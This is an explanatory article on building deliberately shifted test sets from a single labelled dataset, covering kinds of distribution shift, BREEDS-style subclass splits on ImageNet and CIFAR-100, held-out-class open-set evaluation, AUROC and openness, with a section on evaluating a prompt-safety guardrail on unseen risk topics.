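# Building deliberately shifted test sets from one labelled dataset

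## What a shifted split is and what kinds of shift it produces

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. To test it, developers train it on part of their labelled data and count its correct answers on the rest. Usually they divide the data at random. A *shifted split* is a division that makes the two parts differ on purpose, for instance by putting some breeds of dog in the training part and other breeds in the test part. Both parts come from a single labelled dataset, the *corpus*. The training part is the *source*, and the test part is the *target*.

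When a dataset is split at random into training and test images, the error on the test images estimates the error on further images from the same pool. The uncertainty is small and easy to compute. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way. But the estimate holds only for that pool. If every dog in the dataset is a poodle or a terrier, a classifier that has learned "curly or wiry coat" instead of "dog" can score as well on the test images as on the training images. Revealing the mistake would take images of dogs with other coats, such as Dalmatians.

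*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that random splits consistently over-estimated later performance across a varied set of language-processing tasks. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library with 31 ways of dividing a dataset, gives a toy example. On two moons, a small synthetic dataset, one type of classifier scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five splits that kept training and test points as dissimilar as possible. Every split held out 20% of each class, so only the choice of test points differed. The spread among the five matters as much as the drop, because it shows that a score under shift depends on how the test data differ from the training data. The builder therefore has to state which difference the split creates.

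### Why not collect a second dataset

The obvious alternative is to test on data collected elsewhere, but that data differs from the original in many ways at once, even when its collectors try hard to prevent it.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10 they went back to the same pool of images, matched the search keywords within each class, and had two graduate students on the team follow the original labelling instructions. Every classifier still lost accuracy, 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The team attributed this to slightly harder images. A year later, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop, which had looked like a failure to generalise, to a statistical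 bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones for quality. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

Datasets that are matched less carefully differ more. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes a network trained to identify which of three large image collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from. It was right on 84.7% of unseen images, where guessing would give about a third. A classifier trained on one of these collections and tested on another faces whatever differences the network picked up on, in addition to any difference the tester intended to test.

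A split inside one corpus avoids this because the image format, the labellers and the collection procedure are the same on both sides. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) give this as their reason for simulating shifts within existing datasets in *BREEDS*, a set of benchmarks in which training and test data share labels but not subclasses. But differences between classes remain, because a class that moves to the target takes its usual backgrounds, camera angles and share of labelling mistakes with it. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *ControlledShifts* when they argue that re-splitting makes the induced shift the only variation.

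### Two choices that define a split

*ControlledShifts* is about predicting traffic movements for self-driving cars, but its description of a split fits any corpus. The builder chooses two functions. A *characterisation function* c maps each example to a description, and a *splitting function* f uses that description to assign the example to the source or the target. In one of the benchmarks, c scores each traffic scene by how much it matters to safety, and f assigns the top 15% to the target. In another, c summarises the road layout, and f holds out whole clusters of similar layouts. The builder can change either function without changing the other. A split is random when f does not depend on the description.

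The scheme also helps catch a split that does more than its name suggests. In a third benchmark, c counts the road users that don't affect the car's own behaviour, and f holds out the scenes with the most of them. Navarro and colleagues then mask those road users in the held-out scenes but not in the training scenes. The target therefore differs from the training scenes because of both the selection and the masking, and only the selection comes from (c, f).

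In most of what follows, c is the recorded class and f is a list of classes. But f can also assign proportions instead of whole classes. Santurkar and colleagues mention a milder version of their design in which a subclass appears in both the source and the target at different frequencies. For example, f might send 80% of the subclass's images to the source and the rest to the target.

### CIFAR-100

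The running example is CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took from the larger 80 million tiny images collection and labelled. Krizhevsky's home page for the dataset, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 100 classes in 20 groups of five, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Every image has a fine label, such as *willow*, and a coarse label, such as *trees*. Here the fine class is the *subclass* and the group is the *superclass*.

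The two levels make CIFAR-100 useful for shifted splits, because the builder can leave a subclass out of training while keeping others from the same superclass. A subclass or class with no examples in the training data is a *held-out class*. A builder can train on the 500 official training images of each source class, then measure accuracy on the 100 official test images of each source class and of each target class. The *shift gap* is the accuracy on the source classes minus the accuracy on the target classes.

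### The kinds of shift

*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between source and target, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Here x is an image and y is its label. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives this definition in its preface, and later surveys keep it. For example, the task might be to name the superclass, with mostly maples and oaks in the source and mostly palms and pines in the target. A clear picture of a palm is then far more common in the target, but its label is "tree" in both.

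The palms are also a case of *subpopulation shift*, in which the labels stay the same while the mix of subclasses behind them changes. Subpopulation shift describes how a target is made, and the result may or may not also show covariate shift. In the extreme form, none of the target's subclasses appear in the source. For example, a classifier learns "vehicles 1" from bicycles and buses, then has to assign motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains to the same class.

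*Semantic shift* means that the test data contain labels that did not exist in training. If a model is trained on 99 of the fine classes and *rocket* is left out, every rocket in the target is a semantic shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. Other definitions are looser or odd. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats, but its formula requires only that p(y|x) change, which would also cover a new labelling policy for the same pictures. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also requires that p(x) stay the same, which a held-out class can hardly satisfy because its images were not in the training data.

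Wang and colleagues also object that small datasets without an explicit taxonomy, including CIFAR, are poorly suited to defining semantic shift. For CIFAR-100, the objection is only partly right. The fine labels show whether a class was in training, but measuring how far a new class lies from the known ones requires something better than the coarse labels, which are twenty hand-made groups of five classes.

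*Label shift* is a change in the proportions of the labels. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) produced one on CIFAR-100 in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* by cutting the training images of ten superclasses, including fish and people, by a factor of 10 or 100. It is easy to cause label shift by accident. If the target receives four kinds of fish and one kind of tree, and the source keeps the remaining one kind of fish and four kinds of tree, fish outnumber trees four to one in testing after the opposite ratio in training. Part of the performance gap may then come from the changed proportions rather than the unfamiliar fish. Moving the same number of subclasses from each superclass prevents this in CIFAR-100, where all classes are the same size.

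*Domain shift* is a change in the setting, style or origin of the data, such as training on photographs and testing on drawings. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* describes a narrower version, in which the way of measuring something changes but the thing itself does not, as when a camera moves from a bright room to a dark one. CIFAR-100 has no labels for lighting or style, so to create a domain shift one would have to compute c from the pixels. For example, c could be brightness, with the brighter images of every class used for training and the darker ones for testing.

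A split by class produces a domain shift only if the classes also differ in setting or style. Among the aquatic mammals, whales and dolphins presumably appear against open sea more often than beavers do, so a split between them changes the background along with the animal. There is much less reason to expect a change of background in a split between maples and oaks. Someone who calls a class split a domain shift should be able to identify the difference in setting or style.

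### When a class split is a covariate shift

Whether a change of subclasses leaves p(y|x) alone follows from a short calculation. Let s stand for a subclass, p(x|s) for the distribution of images within it, and w(s) for its share of the source. The source is then a mixture:

p(x) = Σₛ w(s) p(x|s)

The label depends only on the subclass, y = g(s); for example, g(palm) = trees. A class split changes the subclass shares w(s) in the target and leaves each p(x|s) as it was. Storkey calls this *mixture component shift*. *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama and Storkey, 2006) had already treated covariate shift as a mixture problem. In Storkey's account, the component each example came from is unknown, but here the fine label identifies it.

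By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an image is the part of the mixture that carries the label, divided by the whole:

p(y|x) = [ Σ over s with g(s) = y of w(s) p(x|s) ] / [ Σ over all s of w(s) p(x|s) ]

Some images are plausible only under subclasses of one label. For example, an image might show a palm or, less plausibly, a willow, but it could only be a tree. For such an image, every non-zero term in the denominator also appears in the numerator, so the ratio is 1 whatever the shares are. If all images are like this, changing the shares changes p(x) but not the ratio, and the split is a covariate shift.

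Suppose a blurred 32-pixel image x could equally be a mouse, which CIFAR-100 puts under small mammals, or a possum, which it puts under medium-sized mammals, so that p(x|mouse) = p(x|possum) and no other subclass fits. If mice and possums are equally common, the probability of "small mammals" given x is 1/2. If possums are three times as common as mice, it is 1/4. If all the mice are in the source and all the possums are in the target, it falls from 1 in the source to 0 in the target. The probability stays the same only if the ratio of mice to possums does. For such images the split is not a covariate shift, and a classifier that learned the source perfectly will be wrong about them in the target. The number of such images depends on the classes, so the builder has to check the data for them.

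Storkey remarks that when sources do not overlap in x, nothing at any one point can confound the prediction. But the source then covers none of the target's inputs. If no training image looks like a palm, p(y|x) for palms is undefined in the source, and "stays the same" is true only in the sense that g would have given the same label had there been any.

This matters because the standard repair for covariate shift is *importance weighting*: multiply the loss on each training example by the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source, so that training imitates the target. Fang and colleagues prove that the method minimises the right quantity when the source covers everything in the target, and that otherwise it always falls short. With R(f) for the true target loss of a classifier f and J(f) for the weighted loss on source data,

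R(f) = J(f) + (loss on target inputs that the source does not cover)

The last term is positive for every f, and no weighting of source examples can reach it.

In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the training data held two of the five subclasses in each superclass and the test data held all five. With equal class sizes, the training data covers 40 of the 100 subclasses, so the correct weight for every training image is 0.4. Weighting therefore doesn't change which classifier is best, because it multiplies every loss by the same constant. In a fully disjoint split, the correct weight is zero for every training image, which leaves nothing to train on.

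Fang and colleagues also show this with a toy example. Points lie in four squares, and the training data cover only the two on the left, red on top and blue below. In one version, the right-hand squares have the same colours, and the weighted classifier extends its boundary across and does well. In the other, the colours on the right are reversed, and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. Performance outside the covered region depends on whether the pattern continues, and this can't be learned from the training data, which are the same in both versions. Fang and colleagues propose adding a few labelled target examples to the training data, ten per class for CIFAR-100. That may be sensible in practice, but the missing subclasses are then no longer unseen.

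### Two designs

Most class splits follow one of two designs, and the same held-out class can serve in either. In the first, the training and test sets share the same labels. For example, a classifier can be trained on the CIFAR-100 superclasses with willows left out, then tested on whether it labels a willow as a tree when the only trees it has seen are maples, oaks, palms and pines. *BREEDS* uses this design, and the natural score is accuracy. The design tests whether a learned category extends to members that were missing from the training data.

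If the same willows are left out and the system is trained on the fine classes, it has no correct label for them. The split then tests whether the system can detect that an image belongs to none of the classes it knows, a task researchers call *open-set recognition*. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random new-class image as more unusual than a random known-class one. Guessing scores 0.5.

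The two abilities conflict, because whatever makes a willow look like any other tree helps in the first design and hurts in the second. Wang and colleagues also note this conflict between coping with a covariate shift and detecting it.

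## Keeping the labels and splitting their subclasses

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry turned the idea of keeping the labels and splitting their subclasses into a standard procedure. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) traces the idea to a 2019 appendix by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. *BREEDS* added a method that works for any dataset with a class hierarchy, and tested whether people can do the task.

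### From a class hierarchy to a split

A class hierarchy is a tree with the broadest category at the root, narrower categories on the branches, and the dataset's original classes as the leaves. To make a split, the builder takes these steps:

1. Pick a depth, counted from the root. Every category at that depth becomes a superclass, and the original classes below it become its subclasses.
2. Set a minimum number of subclasses and drop the superclasses that have fewer.
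3. Draw the same number of subclasses from each remaining superclass.
4. Divide the subclasses of each superclass at random, half to the source and half to the target.
5. Train a classifier on the source images, with the superclasses as labels.
6. Measure its accuracy on unseen images of the source subclasses and on images of the target subclasses.

A depth close to the root gives a few broad superclasses, such as "mammal", and a greater depth gives narrower ones, such as "ape". Raising the minimum in step 2 gives more subclasses per superclass but fewer superclasses. Step 3 guards against an accidental label shift if the original classes are about the same size.

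Santurkar and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They had to repair the hierarchy first because objects whose names are related in meaning can look nothing alike.

The documentation of their software library, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, explains how to make new splits. The user sets the depth and the minimum, and can restrict the task to one branch of the tree, such as living things. Another setting makes the split easier or harder than a random one. One line of the sample code mistakenly builds the loader for the target images from the source dataset. Unless the user corrects it, the "target" score comes from source images and the shift gap will be close to zero.

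CIFAR-100 needs less work because its 20 superclasses already have five subclasses each. Five subclasses can't be split equally between source and target, so the builder has to discard one per superclass or accept an unequal split. Su and colleagues chose three for the source and two for the target, which gives 60 source and 40 target subclasses.

### The four ImageNet tasks

Santurkar and colleagues published four ready-made tasks:

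| Task | Branch of the hierarchy | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | Subclasses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything | 3 | 13 | 20 | 260 |
| Entity-30 | everything | 4 | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| Living-17 | living things | 5 | 17 | 4 | 68 |
| Nonliving-26 | non-living things | 5 | 26 | 4 | 104 |

In the published random split of Living-17, the "ape" superclass has gibbons and orangutans in the source and gorillas and chimpanzees in the target. "Monkey" is another superclass, so a classifier may mistake a gorilla for a monkey.

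The tasks are not large. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists 39,780 training, 4,420 validation and 1,700 test images for Living-17. That is 1,300 training and validation images combined, and 50 test images, for each of the 34 source subclasses.

### Checking that the source is enough

A low target score may mean that the classifier learned something too narrow. It may also mean that the source images lacked the information needed to label the target images, in which case the score is weak evidence about the classifier.

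CIFAR-100 has two superclasses that could cause this problem. *Vehicles 1* contains bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, and *vehicles 2* contains lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Suppose the trains go to the target and the streetcars stay in the source. A train looks more like a streetcar than like a bicycle or a motorcycle, so a good classifier may well put it in *vehicles 2*, and the test will count that as a mistake.

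Santurkar and colleagues looked for such problems by giving the task to crowdworkers. Each annotator saw source images from two superclasses, sorted into two unnamed groups, and then assigned new images to one group or the other. The groups were unnamed because an annotator who reads "ape" can sort gorillas from general knowledge, without using the source images. The new images came from the target subclasses in some rounds and from the source subclasses in others.

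The annotators did well on the source subclasses and only slightly worse on the target subclasses. They also did better with superclasses from the repaired hierarchy than with those taken directly from WordNet, even when the subclasses were familiar. This is fairly good evidence that the four tasks are solvable.

The check is weaker evidence about how hard the classification tasks are. An annotator guessing between two groups is right half the time, while a classifier guessing among 17 superclasses is right about 6% of the time. The pairs were also random, and telling apes from butterflies is much easier than telling apes from monkeys. Even with the names hidden, annotators can use what they already know, since most adults will recognise a group of gibbons and orangutans as apes. For a new split, it would make sense to run the check on the pairs of superclasses that look most alike, because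 a badly placed subclass is most likely to show up there.

### What the 2020 networks scored

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, scored 92.4% on the source subclasses of Living-17 and 58.2% on the target subclasses, a shift gap of 34.2 points. People lost very little accuracy on the same task. Santurkar and colleagues also tried training methods meant to make networks more robust, such as adding noise to the training images, but the gains were small.

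They then retrained only the last layer of the trained network on labelled target images. Accuracy on the target subclasses rose to 86.0%, recovering 27.8 of the 34.2 lost points.

A network like this turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer adds them up with a different set of weights for each label. Retraining the last layer changes only these weights, so the features still came from training on gibbons and orangutans. They nevertheless held enough information to separate gorillas and chimpanzees from the other superclasses most of the time. Most of the loss therefore came from how the original last layer weighted the features, and at most a small part came from information the features lacked.

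The new last layer was trained on labelled gorillas and chimpanzees, so it could rely on some features for gorillas and others for chimpanzees without any feature that all apes share. The 86.0% therefore measures how useful the features are, and doesn't show that the network had learned what an ape is. Only the 58.2% is a score under shift, because the target subclasses were still unseen when it was measured.

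### Later networks

All this dates from 2020, but networks trained from scratch on the same tasks have not improved since. In August 2026, Su and colleagues published results for five architectures, ranging from AlexNet, which dates from 2012, to the more recent ViT-B/16 (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-T. None of them had any pretraining. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Living-17, source | Living-17, target | Nonliving-26, source | Nonliving-26, target |
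|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 84.0 | 45.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 42.5 | 63.2 | 30.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.4 | 57.3 | 80.9 | 42.9 |

Every gap is between 28 and 39 points. With 1,700 test images, the margin of error on a target score is a little over two points either way, so the 56.8% for ResNet-50 is consistent with the 58.2% from 2020. The transformer did worst on both tasks, probably because 40,000 to 60,000 images are too few to train one from scratch.

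The gap was even larger on CIFAR-100. On the split with three source and two target subclasses per superclass, ResNet-18 scored 84.7% on the source and 44.8% on the target.

Su and colleagues tested whether the gap comes from training on superclass labels, which don't require a network to tell a gibbon from an orangutan. They first trained on the subclass labels, then froze the features and fitted a last layer for the superclasses. In twelve comparisons across CIFAR-100, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, this never changed the gap by more than 2.7 points.

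Su and colleagues' main finding is that *confidence*, the probability that a network gives to the label it picks, fell less than it usually does when accuracy drops. When ResNet-50 went from source to target on Living-17, its accuracy fell by 32.4 points but its average confidence fell by only 9.0, from 93.4% to 84.4%. When they instead added noise, blur and other corruptions to the source images until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, confidence fell by 19.0 points on average.

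Low confidence is a poor sign that a subclass is new. As a detector of unseen subclasses on Living-17, it had an AUROC of 0.72. A detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues suggest that training on superclass labels pushes the subclasses of each superclass together, so a new subclass looks like the old ones.

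*Generative classifiers* have done somewhat better. They learn what the images of each label look like and pick the label under which a new image is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports results on Living-17 and Entity-30 for generative classifiers built from diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. At equal source accuracy, they had higher target accuracy than the networks from the original *BREEDS* experiments, by a much larger margin on Entity-30 than on Living-17. The diffusion models were trained from scratch, but they may have relied on a pretrained network to compress the images first, as in the paper's main experiments on other datasets. These classifiers are still too slow for practical use.

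#### Pretrained models

Much of the other recent work starts from pretrained models, whose scores mean something different because the models may already have seen the target subclasses. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares two ways of adapting such models to Living-17. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the whole network to the source images, while *linear probing* trains only a new last layer on them. Fine-tuning did as well as linear probing or better on the source subclasses, but worse on the target subclasses. This held for a model pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images and for two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. Adjusting the features to the source subclasses apparently made them less useful for the target subclasses.

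Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, adapt CLIP to Living-17 and Entity-30 with at most 16 labelled images per class. They also train on web images they had retrieved for ImageNet. ImageNet's classes include the target subclasses, so the web images may include them too. A score obtained this way can't be compared with the 58.2% to show progress on unseen subclasses.

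Su and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a larger split, with 25 superclasses, 383 source subclasses from the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 3,872 target subclasses found only in the full ImageNet collection. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one whose features came from pretraining on the 1,000 classes, which did not include the target subclasses. Pretraining narrowed the accuracy gap only slightly, from 30.3 to 28.0 points, but raised the AUROC of the feature-distance detector from 0.45 to 0.75.

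The four tasks remain in use. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) includes all four in its tests of methods for estimating model performance, with separate test sets for familiar and novel subclasses.

### The same design with text

The design also applies to data other than images. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) applied it to a *guardrail*, a classifier that labels requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Their data came from WildGuardMix, where every unsafe request also has a risk topic, such as violence or fraud. These topics serve as subclasses of the superclass "unsafe".

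Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random, removed all training examples of those topics, and retrained the guardrail. They compared it with the version trained on the full training set. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which combines the share of unsafe requests that the guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Topic of the test requests | Topic in training | Topic held out |
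|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

This comparison tests two classifiers on the same requests, whereas *BREEDS* tests a single classifier on two sets of images. The copyright requests were harder than most even when the topic was in training, and comparing the two classifiers within each topic keeps that difference out of the result.

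Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the guardrail has learned general signs of unsafe requests and doesn't depend on each topic's vocabulary. The results on three of the four topics support this conclusion, but one of the three, "false or misleading information", was an easy test. When it was removed from the training data, another WildGuardMix topic, "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", stayed in, so the guardrail had probably still been trained on very similar requests.

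The copyright result may also be worse than it looks. Only unsafe requests have a topic, so each topic's test set presumably contains no safe ones. If so, false alarms are impossible, and F1 depends only on the share of requests caught. A score of 87.3 would then mean that the guardrail caught about 77% of the copyright requests, and 62.2 would mean about 45%. These test sets also couldn't show whether the retrained guardrail had started to flag more requests in general, including harmless ones, which would raise its score on every held-out topic.

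*Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) uses a less controlled version of this design. Its classifier sorts texts about health and biology into four styles, and its second test set includes three topics absent from training. F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.83 for disinformation and from 0.83 to 0.75 for everyday language, but it rose from 0.84 to 0.96 for "alternative scientific" texts. New topics are unlikely to make a style easier to recognise, so the texts in the two test sets probably differed in difficulty as well.

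### Where the design runs into trouble

The procedure needs a hierarchy whose superclasses suit the inputs. For photographs, the members of each superclass should look alike, and even ImageNet's hierarchy needed repair. If a dataset has no such hierarchy, someone has to group the classes by hand, and the groups then need the same kind of human check.

Biological taxonomy is a ready-made class hierarchy. Su and colleagues used 25 orders from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as superclasses and held out half of the species in each order. The gaps were only 7 to 13 points. One likely reason is that each order had an average of about 137 source species, whereas Living-17 has two source subclasses per superclass.

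A further experiment supports this explanation. On the ImageNet split with 25 superclasses, Su and colleagues varied the number of source subclasses per superclass from one to four, while keeping the number of training images per superclass fixed. Accuracy rose from 26.1% to 45.8% on the target subclasses, but only from 79.8% to 85.8% on the source subclasses. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how many subclasses the source contains, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of source subclasses hard to compare.

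A single average also hides large differences between superclasses. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on the full version of the same split:

| Superclass | Source subclasses | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 | 5.3 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3 | 19.3 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3 | 49.7 |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3 | 81.3 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 | 96.0 |

The network had almost no shift gap on dogs, but on big cats it did about as well as guessing among 25 labels. The number of source subclasses explains part of the pattern, but vegetables and fish had 11 each and lost very different amounts of accuracy. *BREEDS* draws the same number of subclasses from every superclass, which still leaves differences like the one between vegetables and fish.

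The network may have classified some of the unseen big cats as "cat", which is a separate superclass in this split. The test with unnamed groups can settle whether the network failed to generalise or the boundary between the superclasses was unclear in the source images.

Anyone reporting a result on such a split should therefore give the accuracy for each superclass as well as the average. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* uses *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy on any group. If the groups were Living-17's superclasses, this figure would be imprecise, because each superclass has only 100 target images. An accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points.

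## Holding out whole classes

In the second design, the target classes have no label in training, so a network can't correctly label a held-out willow. Ordinary accuracy on willows is therefore undefined, or zero for every network if the builder scores the answers anyway. The builder has to set a different task, and three are common.

The most common is rejection, or open-set recognition. The system labels images of known classes and marks everything else as unknown.

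In *retrieval*, the system ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to a picture of a held-out class, such as willow. It succeeds if other willows come first, and it doesn't have to name them. Recognising individual animals is a related task in which each animal is a class. *DS@GT AnimalCLEF* (2025) describes a system that compares a new photograph with its nearest neighbours among photographs of 404 known animals. Another 54 animals in the validation data and 216 in the test data had no photographs in training, so the system also had to detect when there was no match.

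In *few-shot learning*, the system gets a few labelled images of each held-out class and then labels new ones. For example, it might see one labelled image each of a willow, a tank, an otter, a cup and a lobster, then sort new images into those five classes. Accuracy is again well defined, and random guessing scores 20%. The test measures how much the system learns from so few labelled target examples, whereas such examples would spoil a test on unseen subclasses.

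### Computing AUROC

A detector for the rejection task gives every image a score for how unusual it looks. A simple score is one minus the network's confidence. AUROC measures how well the scores separate new classes from known ones.

Suppose four images of known classes score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three images of new classes score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair a known image with a new one. The new image at 0.3 outscores two of the known images, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.9 outscores all four. The detector therefore ranks 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

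AUROC needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a working system needs one to decide which images to reject. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example rejects two of the three new images and wrongly rejects one of the four known ones. Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019), in *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting*, score such decisions by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of known images that get the right label and the share of new images that are rejected. If the three accepted known images all get the right label, balanced accuracy is (3/4 + 2/3)/2 = 0.71.

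AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier labels known images correctly. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a detector should also flag known images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the known image at 0.7 was misclassified. Its high score lowers the ordinary AUROC, but under their definition the detector was right to score it highly, and the AUROC rises to 11/12, or 0.92. The two figures measure different things, so a report has to state which images count as unknown.

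### Open-set simulation

Since nobody can collect examples of every class a system might meet, researchers hold out some classes of an existing dataset and treat them as unknown. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this *open-set simulation* and describe it in two steps:

1. Divide the classes into known classes and up to three groups of unknown classes, one each for training, validation and testing.
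2. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets.

This gives up to six subsets. The CIFAR-100 benchmark by Kim and colleagues fills all of them. They drew two classes at random from each superclass as the known classes and used the other three as the unknown classes for testing. Their image counts were:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 18,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
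| Unknown classes | 79,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The 79,000 unknown training images are only for methods that learn from examples of unknowns. Most methods don't, and for them this subset is empty. The unknown validation subset can also be empty if no settings need tuning on unknown classes. The known training images are always necessary, and so are both test subsets, because AUROC compares known with unknown test images.

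The known-class test images must also be images the network was not trained on. Networks are usually more confident about images they trained on than about other images of the same class. If the test reused training images of oaks, a detector could separate them from the willows just because the network had trained on those images, and its AUROC would be too high.

All images of the test-only unknown classes can go into the test set, because training uses none of them. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (2018) does this for two collections of malware. In CIFAR-100, it would give 600 test images per held-out class instead of the 100 in the standard test split.

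#### Separate unknowns for tuning

The unknown classes in the test represent whatever the system might meet later. If the builder also uses them to choose a threshold or a training method, the score measures how well the system handles unknowns that the builder has already prepared for.

Good results on small benchmarks can mislead. Wang and colleagues found that *Outlier Exposure*, which trains a network to be unsure about a large set of outside images, was nearly perfect at detecting unknown images on the usual small benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. They attribute most of its earlier success to overlap between the outside images used in training and the unknown images in the test.

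Object detection has a similar case. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) presented ORE, a program that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and labels each one as a known class or as unknown. One of its components needed validation images with labels for the unknown objects. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that ORE also continued training on those images. With its parameters frozen at that stage, its score on known classes fell from 58.45 to 53.96, and it mistook many known objects for unknown ones.

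Gupta, Narayan and colleagues (2022) removed the component from ORE for their comparison in *OW-DETR*. ORE then mistook 10,459 unknown objects for known classes, compared with the 8,234 that Joseph and colleagues had reported. An ordinary detector made 13,396 such mistakes, so ORE lost more than two fifths of its advantage. Some of that loss may come from removing the component rather than from the missing labels.

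Kim and colleagues kept the tuning classes separate by taking them from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, after removing the 42 of its 200 classes that overlapped with CIFAR-100. A builder who wants to use only one dataset can treat some of the known classes as unknown during tuning. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) uses half of the known classes to train a trial classifier and the other half as pretend unknowns for choosing its settings. It then trains the final classifier on all the known classes with those settings. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) also uses pretend unknowns, but looks for settings that work well both with and without them, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

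This uses up no test classes, but the final classifier is trained on twice as many classes as the one the builder tuned. The few classes treated as unknown may also poorly represent the real unknown classes.

The result also depends on which classes the builder holds out, so one simulation is rarely enough. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) describes an early scheme for repeating the simulation. The scheme holds out a combination of P classes and runs ordinary cross-validation on the rest, adding all the held-out examples to each test set. It then repeats this with another combination.

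### Openness

Papers on open-set recognition often report *openness*, which expresses how many of the test classes are new. Schlachter and colleagues use this formula, where N is the number of known classes and M is the number of classes in the test, known and unknown together:

openness = 1 − √(N/M)

A common split of a ten-class dataset has six known and four unknown classes, which gives an openness of 1 − √(6/10) ≈ 0.23. Openness is zero if the test set has no unknown classes.

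Definitions of openness vary. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) gives 13.39% for the same split into six and four classes, which matches an older formula, 1 − √(2N/(M + N)) = 1 − √(12/16) = 0.134. It's safer to report the class counts than openness alone.

Openness is also a weak guide to difficulty. Schlachter and colleagues trained networks on six classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them with 20 to 200 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Openness rose from 0.52 to 0.83, but balanced accuracy stayed about the same for all three methods they compared. The score is an average over the unknown images, so it would change little if the added classes were about as hard to reject as the earlier ones.

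The openness formula doesn't account for how similar the classes are. One CIFAR-100 split could hold out one class from each superclass, and another could hold out four whole superclasses, including all the trees. Both would have 80 known classes, 20 unknown classes and an openness of 0.11. But the detector in the first split has to tell a willow from the oaks, maples, palms and pines it was trained on, while the detector in the second was trained on no trees. A builder can also change the similarity while keeping openness fixed, by swapping known and unknown classes according to a measured distance.

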